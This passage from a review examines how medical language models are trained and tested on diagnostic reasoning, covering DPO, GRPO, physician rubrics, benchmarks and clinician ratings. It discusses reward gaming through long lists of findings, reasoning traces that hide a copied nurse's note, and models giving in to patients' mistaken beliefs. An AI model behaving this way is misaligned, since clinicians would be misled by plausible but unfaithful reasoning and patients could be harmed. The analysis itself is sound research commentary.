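Medical pretraining accounted for most of the accuracy, and RPO closed the remaining gap between accuracy with and without explanations. But RPO weighted the SFT term so heavily that its improvement over DPO may come mainly from further imitation of good explanations. Training on the same explanations with SFT alone would have tested this. Requiring explanations does not always reduce accuracy. It raised the accuracy of the standard instruction-tuned version of the same base model from 0.802 to 0.822, and that of GPT-4o from 0.866 to 0.881.

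Kawakami and colleagues call their result stable reasoning. Equal scores are useful because they mean a user can ask for an explanation without losing accuracy on this exam. But they are weak evidence that the explanations are faithful, because a model that ignored its explanation entirely would also score the same whether or not it was asked to explain.

### GRPO and rule-based rewards

DPO usually trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, whereas group relative policy optimization (GRPO) scores new outputs throughout training. The model writes several outputs for one case, and a program or another model gives each a reward. Training then raises the probability of outputs that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. The group's average replaces the additional network that older reinforcement learning methods trained to predict the expected reward.

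A rule-based reward uses fixed rules to compare the output with a reference answer. The reward in *MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues, 2026), for example, combined scores for diagnosis, findings, urgency and management, with no penalty for length or repetition. The invented example below applies a simple version, with one point for each component, to four outputs for the woman with chest pain.

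| Diagnosis | Mentions sweating and diabetes | Treats as urgent | Orders the blood test | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | +2 |
| Heart attack | No | Yes | Yes | 3 | +1 |
| Reflux | Yes | No | No | 1 | −1 |
| Reflux | No | No | No | 0 | −2 |

GRPO would make the two outputs that diagnose a heart attack more likely, the first more so than the second. Many implementations also divide the last column by the spread of the group's rewards, so that easy and hard cases have similar influence. If all four outputs earned the same reward, the case would have no effect on training.

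This reward improves on RaDaR's check by giving credit for recognising an emergency as well as for naming the disease. It could also encourage a more complete trace, which would help the clinician notice a finding that doesn't fit. But the extra point in the first row is for *mentioning* sweating and diabetes, so a model could earn it by deciding on a heart attack for some other reason and then listing every abnormal finding in the record. Because there is no penalty for length, a longer list can only help the score. The rules also don't check whether the sentences between the findings and the diagnosis are true, or whether the trace leaves out something that influenced the answer, such as the nurse's note.

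### Physicians' rubrics as the reward

Simple rules work poorly for grading open-ended answers, where many good responses are possible. Lyu and colleagues instead used rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a grader can check one at a time, and involved physicians in writing them. They began with 103,575 queries from public collections of chatbot comparisons and kept the 7,034 that were medical. Three physicians independently chose the better of two answers to each query.

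The physicians agreed unanimously on 55.2% of the pairs (random choices would give 25%). For the others, the researchers took the majority's choice. GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric for each question, using the physicians' choice and both answers. One physician suggested revisions and another audited them. If they disagreed, the rubric went through another round. The physicians settled 75.3% of the rubrics in the first round. The work took 111 physicians about 632 hours, or roughly five minutes of physician time per example, and cost about $15,000.

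During GRPO, the model writes eight answers to each question, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, grades them against the physicians' rubric. In a check of 11,446 such judgements, Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1 87.6% of the time. The model therefore learns physicians' preferences indirectly, by learning to write answers that Qwen3-32B grades as meeting their criteria, including some that it grades wrongly.

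Training with the drafted rubrics raised the four-billion-parameter model's score on the hard part of HealthBench from 5.2% to 21.2%, and training with the revised rubrics instead raised it to 22.9%. The physicians' edits added little to this score, although their choices had already guided the drafts. The edits mattered more on a separate test of medical reasoning, where the model scored 39.2% with the drafted rubrics and 46.1% with the revised ones. On a test of safety and ethics, however, it scored higher with the drafted rubrics (85.3%) than with the revised ones (81.7%).

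To reduce the need for new physician work, Lyu and colleagues also condensed the rubrics into 119 general principles that GPT-5.1 could use to write rubrics for new questions. Adding 16,872 such questions raised the hard HealthBench score to 27.2%, while the reasoning score was 44.7%. They conclude that their method mainly improves helpfulness and safety, and that its gains in multi-step reasoning are not consistently significant. This fits the training data, since the questions came from ordinary chatbot users and the rubrics describe what a good answer contains without comparing the steps that produced it.

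### SFT compared with SFT plus DPO

Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) directly tested what DPO adds to SFT in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*. They trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on four clinical tasks. The table gives each score before fine-tuning, after SFT, and after SFT plus DPO. The F1 score combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its reported cases that are correct, and 1 is perfect.

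| Task | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Classification: urinary infection or not (F1) | 0.63 → 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.73 → 0.97 → 0.97 |
| Clinical reasoning: open-ended exam questions (accuracy) | 7% → 28% → 36% | 22% → 33% → 40% |
| Summarising discharge notes (rating out of 5) | 4.11 → 4.21 → 4.34 | 3.93 → 3.98 → 4.08 |
| Triage: doctor or medical assistant (F1) | 0.55 → 0.58 → 0.74 | 0.49 → 0.52 → 0.66 |
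| Triage: urgent or not (F1) | 0.81 → 0.79 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.87 → 0.85 |

(The abstract gives 0.52 for Mistral's choice of responder after SFT, while the results section gives 0.58.)

DPO did not improve classification, where the explicit rule was to look for white cells in the urine together with urinary symptoms. It significantly improved both Llama and Mistral at clinical reasoning, summarization and choosing who should answer a patient's message. It clearly improved Llama's judgments of urgency, but not Mistral's. DPO also needed about two to four times as much computing time as SFT.

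Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word associations, while DPO, by contrasting good and bad answers, lets a model recognise more complex patterns, which resembles better understanding. Their scores are consistent with this but do not test it. DPO also gave the models new information by showing them tempting wrong answers, which helps with an exam whether or not it deepens understanding. Too little SFT is a less likely explanation for the difference in scores, because the researchers continued SFT until its validation error levelled off.

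The result is harder to apply to diagnostic traces because the training pairs for clinical reasoning contained no reasoning. The preferred output was the exam's correct answer, and the rejected output was a randomly chosen wrong option. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on a "clinical reasoning" task by seven or eight percentage points without comparing any traces. When DPO on full traces improves a model's diagnoses, the cause may therefore be better reasoning or a direct shift towards the right answers.

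GPT-4 wrote the preferred summaries and also graded the final ones, so part of the gain in summarisation may reflect a closer match to GPT-4's style. Both models were small and are now old. Savage and colleagues expect the pattern to hold in larger models but tested none above ten billion parameters.

### What a preference can reward

Across these projects, an output may be preferred because its diagnosis is correct, its trace is well written, or it agrees with local practice. Training on any of these preferences can make traces more plausible without making them more faithful.

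When preference pairs are labelled by which diagnosis is correct, the label is the same however the model reached the diagnosis. Suppose the nurses' notes in the training records usually give the right diagnosis. A model that copies it from the note and adds a textbook explanation will then produce many preferred outputs, and DPO will reinforce both the copying and the explanation. Clinicians will probably find the reasoning traces more convincing after training because more of them end in the right disease, although none mentions the note. On harder cases, the same preference could improve faithfulness. If the model can reach the diagnosis only by working through its written steps, training for correct answers will favour traces that it actually uses.

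A preference for well-written traces can make a model less likely to disclose what its answer was based on. For the woman with chest pain, one trace might state that burning pain and a normal ECG favour reflux, while another states that the answer rests mainly on the nurse's suspicion. Most physicians would probably choose the first as better medicine. DPO would then train the model not to mention the nurse's suspicion, but the model could still use the note. A rubric could have the same effect. Lyu and colleagues' prompt for writing rubrics from principles calls for behaviours that a grader can verify directly from the text, and a grader cannot tell from the text that the model relied on a note it did not mention.

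A reasoning trace that agrees with local practice is familiar to the people who read it. In Savage and colleagues' triage task, one of the researchers, a physician, sorted messages from Stanford's clinics by written criteria, and the study used those decisions both as training labels and as the test standard. The rise in Llama's score from 0.58 to 0.74 therefore shows closer agreement with that physician, which a clinic with different staffing might not want.

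The same thing could happen with a diagnostic trace. If a hospital requires a second blood test several hours after any chest pain begins, its physicians will prefer traces that include the rule, and a model trained on their choices may include it in every trace about chest pain. Staff there would recognise their protocol and trust the trace more, while staff at a hospital with another protocol might find it odd. Neither group would learn from that sentence why the model had suggested reflux, but it would still be useful in this woman's case, because the second test would reveal the heart attack.

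## Benchmark tests of diagnostic accuracy and of the errors that remain

Training on diagnostic reasoning usually raises a model's scores on written cases, especially if the model is small. Large general-purpose models also do well without that training, but every model still makes mistakes that a clinician would have to catch. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of cases with reference answers, measure the gain in accuracy better than the danger of these mistakes.

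### Scores before and after training on case reports

Wu and colleagues designed MedCaseReasoning to test a model's reasons as well as its diagnosis. They started with 98,994 open-access case reports and kept the 28,313 that contained the word "differential", because those reports were likely to discuss alternative diagnoses. A language model turned each report into a case presentation, a list of the clinicians' reasons and a final diagnosis. The presentation ended before the point where the report revealed the diagnosis. The researchers removed reports with thin presentations, no stated diagnosis or fewer than two plausible alternatives. A second language model compared the remaining cases with their source articles, and 14,489 passed. The training set has 13,092 cases, and the test set has 897 that scored highly for clear reasoning.

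Each model attempts every test case ten times, and another language model checks its diagnoses against the reference. The main accuracy figure counts a case as solved if any of the ten attempts is right. The other measure, reasoning recall, is the average share of the clinicians' reasons that the model's trace mentions:

Reasoning recall = (1/*N*) Σᵢ |*R*ᵢ ∩ *T*ᵢ| / |*R*ᵢ|

Here *N* is the number of cases, *R*ᵢ is the set of reasons in the report for case *i*, and *T*ᵢ is the set of reasons in the model's trace. If a report gives three reasons and the trace mentions one of them, recall for that case is one third.

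| Model | Reasoning recall | Accuracy, one attempt | Accuracy, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before → after SFT | 45.1% → 48.5% | 16.1% → 27.8% | 33.2% → 47.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before → after SFT | 32.4% → 48.6% | 17.4% → 24.9% | 28.7% → 42.5% |
| MedReason 8B, before → after SFT | 40.7% → 52.2% | 24.8% → 30.3% | 38.2% → 50.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, no added training | 64.2% | 32.0% | 48.0% |
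| OpenAI o3, no added training | Full trace not public | 47.0% | 64.5% |

The paper's abstract gives average relative gains of 29% in accuracy and 41% in recall, but its detailed scores imply the reverse, with best-of-ten accuracy rising by 41% and recall by 29%. These gains are percentages of the starting score, so Llama's 44% gain in accuracy means it solved about 15 more cases out of every 100.

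Best-of-ten accuracy overstates how useful a model would be at the bedside, because a clinician with ten different answers would still have to work out which one was right without a reference diagnosis. The fine-tuned MedReason model beats DeepSeek-R1 on the best of ten attempts but not on a single attempt, when MedReason is wrong about 70% of the time. All three fine-tuned models also improved on 302 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that were not used in fine-tuning, but MedReason's single-attempt accuracy on those cases rose only from 16.9% to 17.9%.

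### Recall of clinicians' reasons

Reasoning recall can show whether a model considered the same alternatives as clinicians. Wu and colleagues found that untrained models commonly left out a candidate diagnosis or a finding that ruled out a common disease. One model diagnosed Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection, in a patient who had adult-onset Still's disease, an inflammatory illness. The clinicians had rejected the infection because the rash was salmon-coloured and worsened when the fever spiked. The model's trace left this out, so a reader who noticed would have had reason to doubt the answer.

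The measure doesn't penalise false or irrelevant statements. Wu and colleagues chose not to count extra reasons as errors because a case report may not list every valid one. This gives long traces an advantage, and recall rose with trace length across the models they tested (correlation 0.79).

One of their examples shows how a faulty trace can earn full marks. The patient had psychotic symptoms after a liver transplant, and the fine-tuned Llama correctly diagnosed schizophrenia and mentioned all three of the clinicians' reasons. Its trace also considered whether the patient had stopped taking anti-rejection drugs and was rejecting the liver, but dismissed this because the level of one drug was low. Missed doses would cause a low level, so the finding supports that possibility.

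The rise in accuracy may also explain part of the rise in recall. For each case, the researchers graded a trace from a correct attempt if there was one, so a model that solved more cases had more successful traces in its sample. The counting seems reliable, since a physician agreed with 84 of 89 automated decisions. Even so, high recall is evidence only of plausibility, and of just one part of it.

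### Better labels with fewer explanations

Training can make a model more accurate while also causing it to stop explaining its answers. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification*, Wei, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to read a radiologist's report on a chest X-ray and list which of 13 conditions the report recorded. This is easier than diagnosing a patient, because the radiologist has already interpreted the image. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 2,000 reports that GPT-4o had labelled, with no reasoning in the training examples. All three models became more accurate, but Llama stopped explaining its answers and only repeated the list of conditions.

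The researchers then applied GRPO, rewarding the models for correct labels and for including some reasoning in the required format. They tested the three models on three sets of reports, and GRPO raised the F1 score in eight of the nine combinations. It also restored some of Llama's explanations. Two radiologists compared explanations from before and after GRPO for 50 reports. One preferred the later version in 30 cases and the earlier one in 17. The other preferred the later version in 18 and the earlier one in 11. They had no preference in their remaining cases.

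The reward did not depend on whether the explanation supported the labels. When the second stage was SFT on just 200 examples with written reasoning instead of GRPO, the explanations were better but the labels were generally less accurate. A developer who chose between the two methods on accuracy alone would therefore have picked GRPO, despite its weaker explanations.

The finished system also produces the explanation separately from the decision. The trained model answers several times, and a majority vote determines the labels. The original model, without the added training, then merges the explanations into one. The clinician therefore reads a rationale written by a model that did not choose the labels, and that rationale may hide disagreements among the trained model's answers.

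### Specialised training and the model underneath

RaDaR's results are good evidence for specialised training on rare diseases. Chen and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the true disease was among the model's five suggestions. On published cases that stopped before any decisive test, RaDaR scored 42.5%, compared with 38.4% for gpt-oss-120b, an open general model from OpenAI with almost four times as many parameters. With the decisive evidence included, RaDaR scored 70.3%. On patient records from Peking Union Medical College Hospital, it scored 66.9%, compared with 62.1% for gpt-oss-120b and 61.8% for DeepSeek-R1. It also ranked first at three other hospitals, although its scores there ranged from 48.1% to 84.1%.

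On the cases without decisive tests, RaDaR's lead grew to 6.9 percentage points for the rarest diseases, where its synthetic patients added most to the training data. It is also small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers without sending patient records elsewhere. But Chen and colleagues compared it only with open models, which excludes the strongest general-purpose models.

RaDaR was also tested on the past records of 113 patients, visit by visit. In 61% of patients, it listed the final diagnosis before the clinicians first recorded suspecting it, and the average lead across the whole group was 1.87 months. The list could contain ten diseases, and the lead time does not account for the work of investigating the wrong ones. RaDaR scored 0.47 and gpt-oss-120b scored 0.41 on a measure of how much earlier each model found the diagnosis, so a general model would have provided much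 of the same benefit.

Isolating the effect of medical training requires two versions of the same model. *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* (Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula, 2026) compared Google's Gemma 3 with MedGemma, a version that Google trained further on medical data. Both were tested on 7,663 questions from established medical collections and 655 from Israeli exams for doctors in specialist training. The Israeli questions are less likely to have appeared in the models' training data. The table gives results for the versions with 27 billion parameters.

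| Questions and method | Gemma 3 | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Established collections, direct answer | 55.3% | 59.9% |
| Established collections, majority of five reasoned answers | 61.2% | 76.9% |
| Israeli exams, direct answer | 48.1% | 48.1% |
| Israeli exams, majority of five reasoned answers | 52.1% | 57.3% |

Medical training helped most when the model reasoned through each question several times and its most common answer was used. On the Israeli exams, the advantage shrank to about five points with this method, close to the margin of error, and disappeared when the model answered directly. The model did not reach the 65% pass mark with any method, with or without medical training.

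In the smaller, four-billion-parameter versions, medical training lowered the best score on the Israeli exams from 52.5% (Gemma) to 43.2% (MedGemma). Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula suggest that the training pushed the small model towards confident, template-like clinical answers, including wrong ones. They did not test this explanation directly. If it is correct, clinicians would find such a model especially hard to second-guess.

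Results from Google's AMIE, a conversational medical system, suggest that better general models can make specialised engineering unnecessary. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Saab, Stutz and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that manages patients over several visits. According to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, the paper's supplementary experiments separated the contribution of the base model from that of AMIE's two-agent design, guideline matching and specialised training. The full setup greatly improved results with Gemini 1.5 Flash but gave almost no advantage with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash.

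This is compatible with the MedGemma result. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula kept the same base model and changed its training, while the AMIE experiments moved a whole package to a better base model and covered treatment as well as diagnosis. Medical training can improve a particular model, but a later general model can still match the result without it. A hospital that adopts a specialised model would therefore need to compare it with each new general model.

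### General-purpose models against physicians

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, published in *Science* in April 2026, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested o1-preview, a general-purpose reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. The 2024 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, compares the model with board-certified physicians on randomly selected patients from a Boston emergency department. The model and the physicians gave diagnoses at triage, at the first assessment by a doctor, and at admission to hospital.

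Other physicians then judged the answers for 76 patients without knowing who or what had written them. At triage, o1-preview gave the right diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases, according to epocrates, a medical reference service, while the two attending physicians did so in 55.3% and 50.0%. This was the model's largest lead, and it came when the least information was available. The model was ahead by nine and thirteen patients, but the sample is too small to estimate the lead precisely. The cases came from real records rather than polished case reports. Everyone worked from text, so the physicians could not use what they would have seen or heard at the bedside.

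Microsoft's MAI-DxO also uses general-purpose models. It prompts a model to play a panel of physicians who propose diagnoses, choose questions and tests, and challenge each other. *Science* published a study of the system in October 2026, and IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the main results. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with access to reference material diagnosed 36.1%. On 325 emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and the physicians scored 46.8%. The *New England Journal of Medicine* cases are unusually hard, and UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that the comparison left out the specialists and teams who normally handle them.

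Most of MAI-DxO's accuracy came from its underlying model. The figures below are for the complex cases and come from UA.News and Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*.

| Model | Alone, with a short prompt | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | Almost 69% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | About 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | Almost 87% |

The weakest model gained the most, as in the AMIE experiments, but GPT-5.5 does not fit the pattern. It is newer than GPT-5 but scored lower without the panel, which raised its score by about 15 points. On the emergency cases, the panel made almost no difference to either GPT model, and GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it.

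Models can thus reach high accuracy on difficult cases without training on experts' reasoning. Such training is more clearly useful when a hospital needs its own small model or sees very rare diseases, or when clinicians want reasoning traces that cover the alternatives they would consider themselves.

### Errors that a clinician would have to catch

An accuracy score gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose two models each misdiagnose five of 100 patients with chest pain, so both score 95%. The first model diagnoses heart attacks in five patients who have reflux, and they get an unnecessary blood test. The second diagnoses reflux in five patients who are having heart attacks, and they are sent home.

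Tests of triage come closer to measuring harm, because they separate emergencies from cases that can wait. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which ChatGPT Health, a service for consumers, underrated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. In the paper's own test, OpenEvidence, a service for physicians, tended to err in the safer direction. Products built on language models can therefore differ greatly in how often they miss an emergency, and a benchmark that scores only the name of the disease would not reveal this difference.

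Models sometimes report findings that the patient does not have. The radiology study gives a rough idea of how common these errors are, because the models were supposed to list only conditions stated in the report. On a set of 1,000 reports, 45% of the conditions that Llama listed before training matched the reference labels. This share rose to 78% after SFT and was 77% after GRPO, so almost a quarter of the conditions that the fully trained model listed were absent from the reference. GPT-4o wrote the reference labels for this set, so some of the mismatches may be its mistakes. A clinician can catch an invented finding by checking the record, but a fluent trace gives little sign of which statements to check.

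Models can also err by accepting what the patient believes. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, turned 1,273 licensing-exam questions into conversations in which GPT-4o mini played the patient. In the biased version, the patient was convinced of a wrong answer, emphasised the facts that supported it, and mentioned but played down the facts against it. After three rounds of conversation, the model being tested chose one of four answers. In a further test, the researchers gave the finished conversation to o1-mini, a reasoning model, to choose the answer.

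| Model in the conversation | Neutral patient | Biased patient | Biased patient, o1-mini chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 72.8% |
| o1-mini | 87.2% | 85.1% | – |

GPT-3.5 Turbo fell to the level of random guessing, and 81% of its errors matched the patient's mistaken belief. If its errors had been random, a third would have matched. The three Gemini 1.5 models lost between 7 and 26 points. Warning the models about bias had mixed effects, improving GPT-4o by 2.2 points but worsening GPT-4o mini by 2.5. Telling them to consider all relevant medical aspects helped all six conversational models, but only by 2.5 to 5.5 points.

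The simulated patients were more stubborn than most real ones and often used textbook language, so the losses are probably larger than in ordinary consultations. The models are also old, and o1-mini's small loss suggests that reasoning models are less affected by this pressure. But o1-mini's accuracy with biased patients fell from 85.1% when it asked the questions itself to between 63.7% and 75.5% when it received a transcript from one of the other six models. The earlier model's replies had become part of the evidence, as the nurse's "reflux?" became part of the record for the woman with chest pain.

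### Cases that someone else prepared

Published cases may have been in a model's original training data, which is called contamination. More than four fifths of the reports in MedCaseReasoning date from before 2024, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out contamination of RaDaR's public benchmarks. Contamination affects a comparison with physicians more than a comparison of one model before and after training, since both versions of the model share the same original training data. The private hospital records in Chen and colleagues' study and the Boston study are much less likely to be contaminated.

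Case reports are also tidier than patients, because their authors leave out findings that led nowhere. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, said in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." Tidying can also make a case harder to diagnose. Physicians who reviewed 100 cases from MedCaseReasoning accepted 92% of the final diagnoses as true to the article and reasonably inferable from the case, so even a perfect diagnostician might not score 100%.

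When Chen and colleagues gave RaDaR a list of standardised findings instead of the full notes from Peking Union, its accuracy fell from 66.9% to 35.1%. They attribute part of the drop to errors and lost detail in producing the list. The full notes may also contain hints about the diagnosis, because doctors record what they think is relevant. The researchers cut each record before the first explicit mention of the diagnosis, but an earlier line about an unusual test could still reveal what a specialist suspected.

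MAI-DxO's benchmark removes some of this help. As *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes it, the model starts with a short summary and has to request each further detail from a "gatekeeper", another model that has the case file and reveals only what the request covers. This measures how well the model chooses questions and diagnostic tests, but not whether it can get a clear history from someone who is frightened or confused.

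Models have difficulty choosing what to ask even when they are given the diagnosis. *DiagTrace* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave four models the opening of a case report and the final diagnosis, then allowed them up to 15 turns to collect the supporting evidence. Across 225 cases, the models retrieved between 58% and 67% of the documented findings. Some of what they missed, such as later treatment, was not needed for the diagnosis, but they also asked about the physical examination in only 25% to 42% of the cases whose report included one. In a small comparison on 16 cases, GPT-4.1 mini retrieved only about two percentage points more of the findings than a fixed list of questions used for every patient, while the best model retrieved 21 points more than the list.

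A benchmark version of the chest pain case would probably mention the woman's sweating and diabetes, because its author would know that she was having a heart attack. In the emergency department, someone has to ask about them, and a nurse who already suspects reflux may not ask.

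## Clinicians' ratings of the written reasoning

Accuracy scores do not measure the quality of the written reasoning, which is the part of the output a clinician would read. Several research teams have therefore asked clinicians to grade it. Their results suggest that training can make the reasoning look better to clinicians. But clinicians often disagree about the same piece of reasoning, and their grades do not always depend on whether the answer is right.

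### How a rating study works

In a typical study, clinicians read a case and one or more traces without being told who or what wrote them. They then use a rubric, which may involve scoring qualities such as logic from 1 to 5, marking each type of error, or choosing the better trace. Hiding the source keeps opinions about AI from affecting the scores, although clinicians can still recognize a model by its style.

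Ratings can also depend on whether the raters know the correct diagnosis. A rater who sees only the trace that attributes the woman's chest pain to reflux might rate its logic highly. A rater who knows that she had a heart attack will look for what is missing from the trace. Knowing the diagnosis helps raters find medical errors, but the doctor on duty would have to judge the trace without knowing it.

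Many rubrics are based on tools for grading trainee doctors. One such tool, IDEA, scores a doctor's written notes on the summary of the case, the differential diagnosis, the explanation and the alternatives considered. Jiang and colleagues point out that these tools rely on the assumption that what people write is a meaningful account of their thinking. That assumption needs testing for language models.

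*A generalist medical language model for disease diagnosis assistance* describes a framework that MedFound's developers built to evaluate the model, with eight clinical measures covering capabilities such as summarising the medical record, diagnostic reasoning and risk management. The developers used this framework alongside a comparison with physicians and a study of physicians working with the model, and concluded that MedFound could feasibly assist with diagnosis. Clinicians would need to rate different versions of the same model, not just the finished system, to show which stage of training accounts for the ratings.

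### Four versions of an infertility model

*The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, published in September 2026, compares versions in this way. The researchers used 8,201 patient records from one hospital in Chengdu, China, and kept 821 for testing. They started from OpenBioLLM-8B, an open medical model with eight billion parameters, and used SFT to teach it to write its reasoning followed by five decisions: the type of infertility, the diagnosis, the method of assisted reproduction, the drug regimen for stimulating the ovaries, and the starting dose.

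Two experts prepared the reasoning for six common cases, and ChatGPT-4o imitated those examples to produce the rest of the training traces.

The researchers then made three more versions from the SFT model. They trained one further with DPO and another with GRPO. The GRPO reward added up the correctness of four of the five decisions and did not score the reasoning. The third version had no further training, but its prompt included treatment guidelines to consult when it was unsure.

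| Version | Infertility type | Method | Drug regimen | Average of the three | Mean dose error (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 92.6% | 73.8% | 63.7% | 76.7% | 43.9 |
| SFT with guidelines in the prompt | 90.8% | 74.8% | 59.4% | 75.0% | 48.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 92.2% | 75.0% | 60.9% | 76.0% | 45.1 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 92.6% | 76.5% | 62.4% | 77.1% | 44.9 |

GRPO had the highest average, but by less than half a percentage point, and SFT did better on the drug regimen and dose. GRPO's improvement in choosing the method was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. GRPO reproduced the full charted diagnosis in 20.3% of cases, compared with 16.1% for SFT.

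Two specialists in reproductive medicine, both co-authors of the study, then reviewed the SFT and GRPO outputs for 100 of the test cases without knowing which model had written each one. They also chose the best response from the SFT output, the GRPO output and a third response that presented the plan from the patient's chart.

| Reviewers' judgement | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (mean out of 5) | 4.17 | 4.08 |
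| Diagnostic accuracy (mean out of 5) | 4.04 | 3.99 |
| Feasibility of treatment (mean out of 5) | 4.21 | 4.09 |
| Outputs with unsupported or irrelevant content ("hallucination") | 18.5% | 15% |
| Chosen as the best of three | 51.2% | 26.2% |

The reviewers chose the charted plan in the remaining 22.6% of cases. This does not show that the SFT model reasons better than a physician, because only the decisions in the third response came from the chart. ChatGPT-4o wrote the reasoning for them afterwards, and specialists edited it. The researchers also warn that the reviewers may have preferred the models' responses because they were more complete than the brief charted plans.

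Most of the unsupported content was harmless, such as an invented breast cyst that was irrelevant to treatment. But the reviewers judged 10 of the 67 flagged instances potentially unsafe. The researchers consider both models unfit for clinical use.

### The "alignment paradox" and its evidence

The researchers call their result an "alignment paradox", meaning that the same training that improves a model's scores on final answers may make its reasoning and treatment plans seem worse to physicians. They reasonably suggest that GRPO put no pressure on the model to preserve good reasoning because the reward covered only the answers.

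The evidence for the paradox is weak, however. None of the differences in mean scores was statistically significant after correction. The preference for SFT over GRPO was significant, at 66.2% of direct comparisons, but it came mostly from one reviewer, who preferred SFT 77.5% of the time, compared with 54% for the other.

The two reviewers also agreed on the scores only about as often as expected by chance. They gave the same score 41% of the time and came within one point of each other 93.7% of the time. Of all their scores, 62% were 4, 24% were 5 and 14% were 3, so two people drawing scores at random in those proportions would match about 46% of the time and come within one point about 93% of the time. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement in which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.05.

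The researchers argue that kappa is unreliable when scores cluster like this, and they report two alternative measures of agreement, with values of 0.26 and 0.32. But the calculation for the lower value sets chance agreement at only 20%, as if the reviewers had used all five scores equally often.

A third piece of evidence is that GRPO lowered the model's automatic scores for identifying patients who needed sperm injected directly into the egg. The researchers count this as independent support for the paradox, but it is a loss of accuracy in one group of patients and does not measure the quality of the reasoning. They suggest a simpler cause for the loss: the results of semen tests appeared only in the free text of the records.

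Feasibility scores hardly depended on whether the plan matched the chart. SFT outputs whose dose matched exactly averaged 4.23, and those with a different dose averaged 4.19. For GRPO, outputs with a different dose scored slightly higher (4.10 against 4.07). Mismatches in regimen or method also made little difference. Some mismatches may have been sensible alternatives, since another hospital might treat the same patient differently. The researchers conclude that the reviewers judged the coherence of the whole plan. If so, a coherent but mistaken plan could score well.

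### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

Clinicians rated models' written reasoning higher after reinforcement learning when the reward covered the reasoning. In *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) started with a rubric written by five psychiatrists. A response can earn two points for each of five medical elements: the cause of the illness, the symptoms, the examination findings, the differential diagnosis and the treatment. It also gains or loses one point for clarity and one for organisation.

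The researchers trained a reward model on 18,569 examples from 4,474 psychiatry articles to apply this rubric. The reward model then scored outputs during GRPO, so psychiatrists did not have to grade each one. They call the method ClinMPO.

On 1,737 difficult multiple-choice questions about psychiatry, ClinMPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 28.3% to 32.4%, compared with 31.0% for GRPO with a reward for correct answers only. Medical students averaged 30.9%. The gain over the original model is probably somewhat inflated, because the test consists of questions that at least five of 13 models had got wrong. Qwen3-8B was one of the 13, so the selection favoured questions it had got wrong. On three sets of medical questions outside psychiatry, the same training added less than one percentage point.

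Three clinicians then compared the original model's reasoning with ClinMPO's on 521 of the questions. They did not know which model wrote each response, but they could see the correct answer.

| Quality | Better after training | Worse after training |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity and concision | 63.9% | About 2.5% |
| Organisation and logical coherence | 44.7% | 2.1% |
| Medical accuracy and completeness | 48.9% | 22.3% |

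The medical content got worse in more than a fifth of cases, but the presentation almost never did. Part of the reason may be that the original model wrote badly. In one published example, it kept switching between options and wrote that it was "a bit torn", while ClinMPO's response stated the problem and the answer directly. This difference also makes the two models easy to tell apart, even without labels.

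The reward model also agreed with the clinicians more often on style than on medical content. When both had a preference between two responses, they chose the same one in all 152 cases for clarity, 70 of 72 for organisation, and 147 of 205 for medical content. The rubric gives medical content the most weight, but the training signal for it is less reliable.

ClinMPO's result is compatible with the infertility study's because the two studies made different comparisons. Reviewers in the infertility study compared a model after SFT with the same model after GRPO. Lin and colleagues' clinicians compared an untrained model with one that had been through both SFT and reinforcement learning, so SFT may account for some of the improvement. The reward is also a plausible reason for the different outcomes, since ClinMPO's covered the qualities that the clinicians later graded. To test this, clinicians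 would have to rate ClinMPO against ordinary GRPO.

### When training turned a right answer wrong

Lin and colleagues also looked separately at questions where training had changed the answer from right to wrong. The table shows the average change in the clinicians' scores.

| Original model's answer → ClinMPO's answer | Medical accuracy (0 to 10) | Clarity (−1 to 1) | Organisation (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
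| Wrong → right | +2.18 | +0.85 | +0.99 |
| Wrong → wrong | +0.42 | +0.91 | +0.24 |
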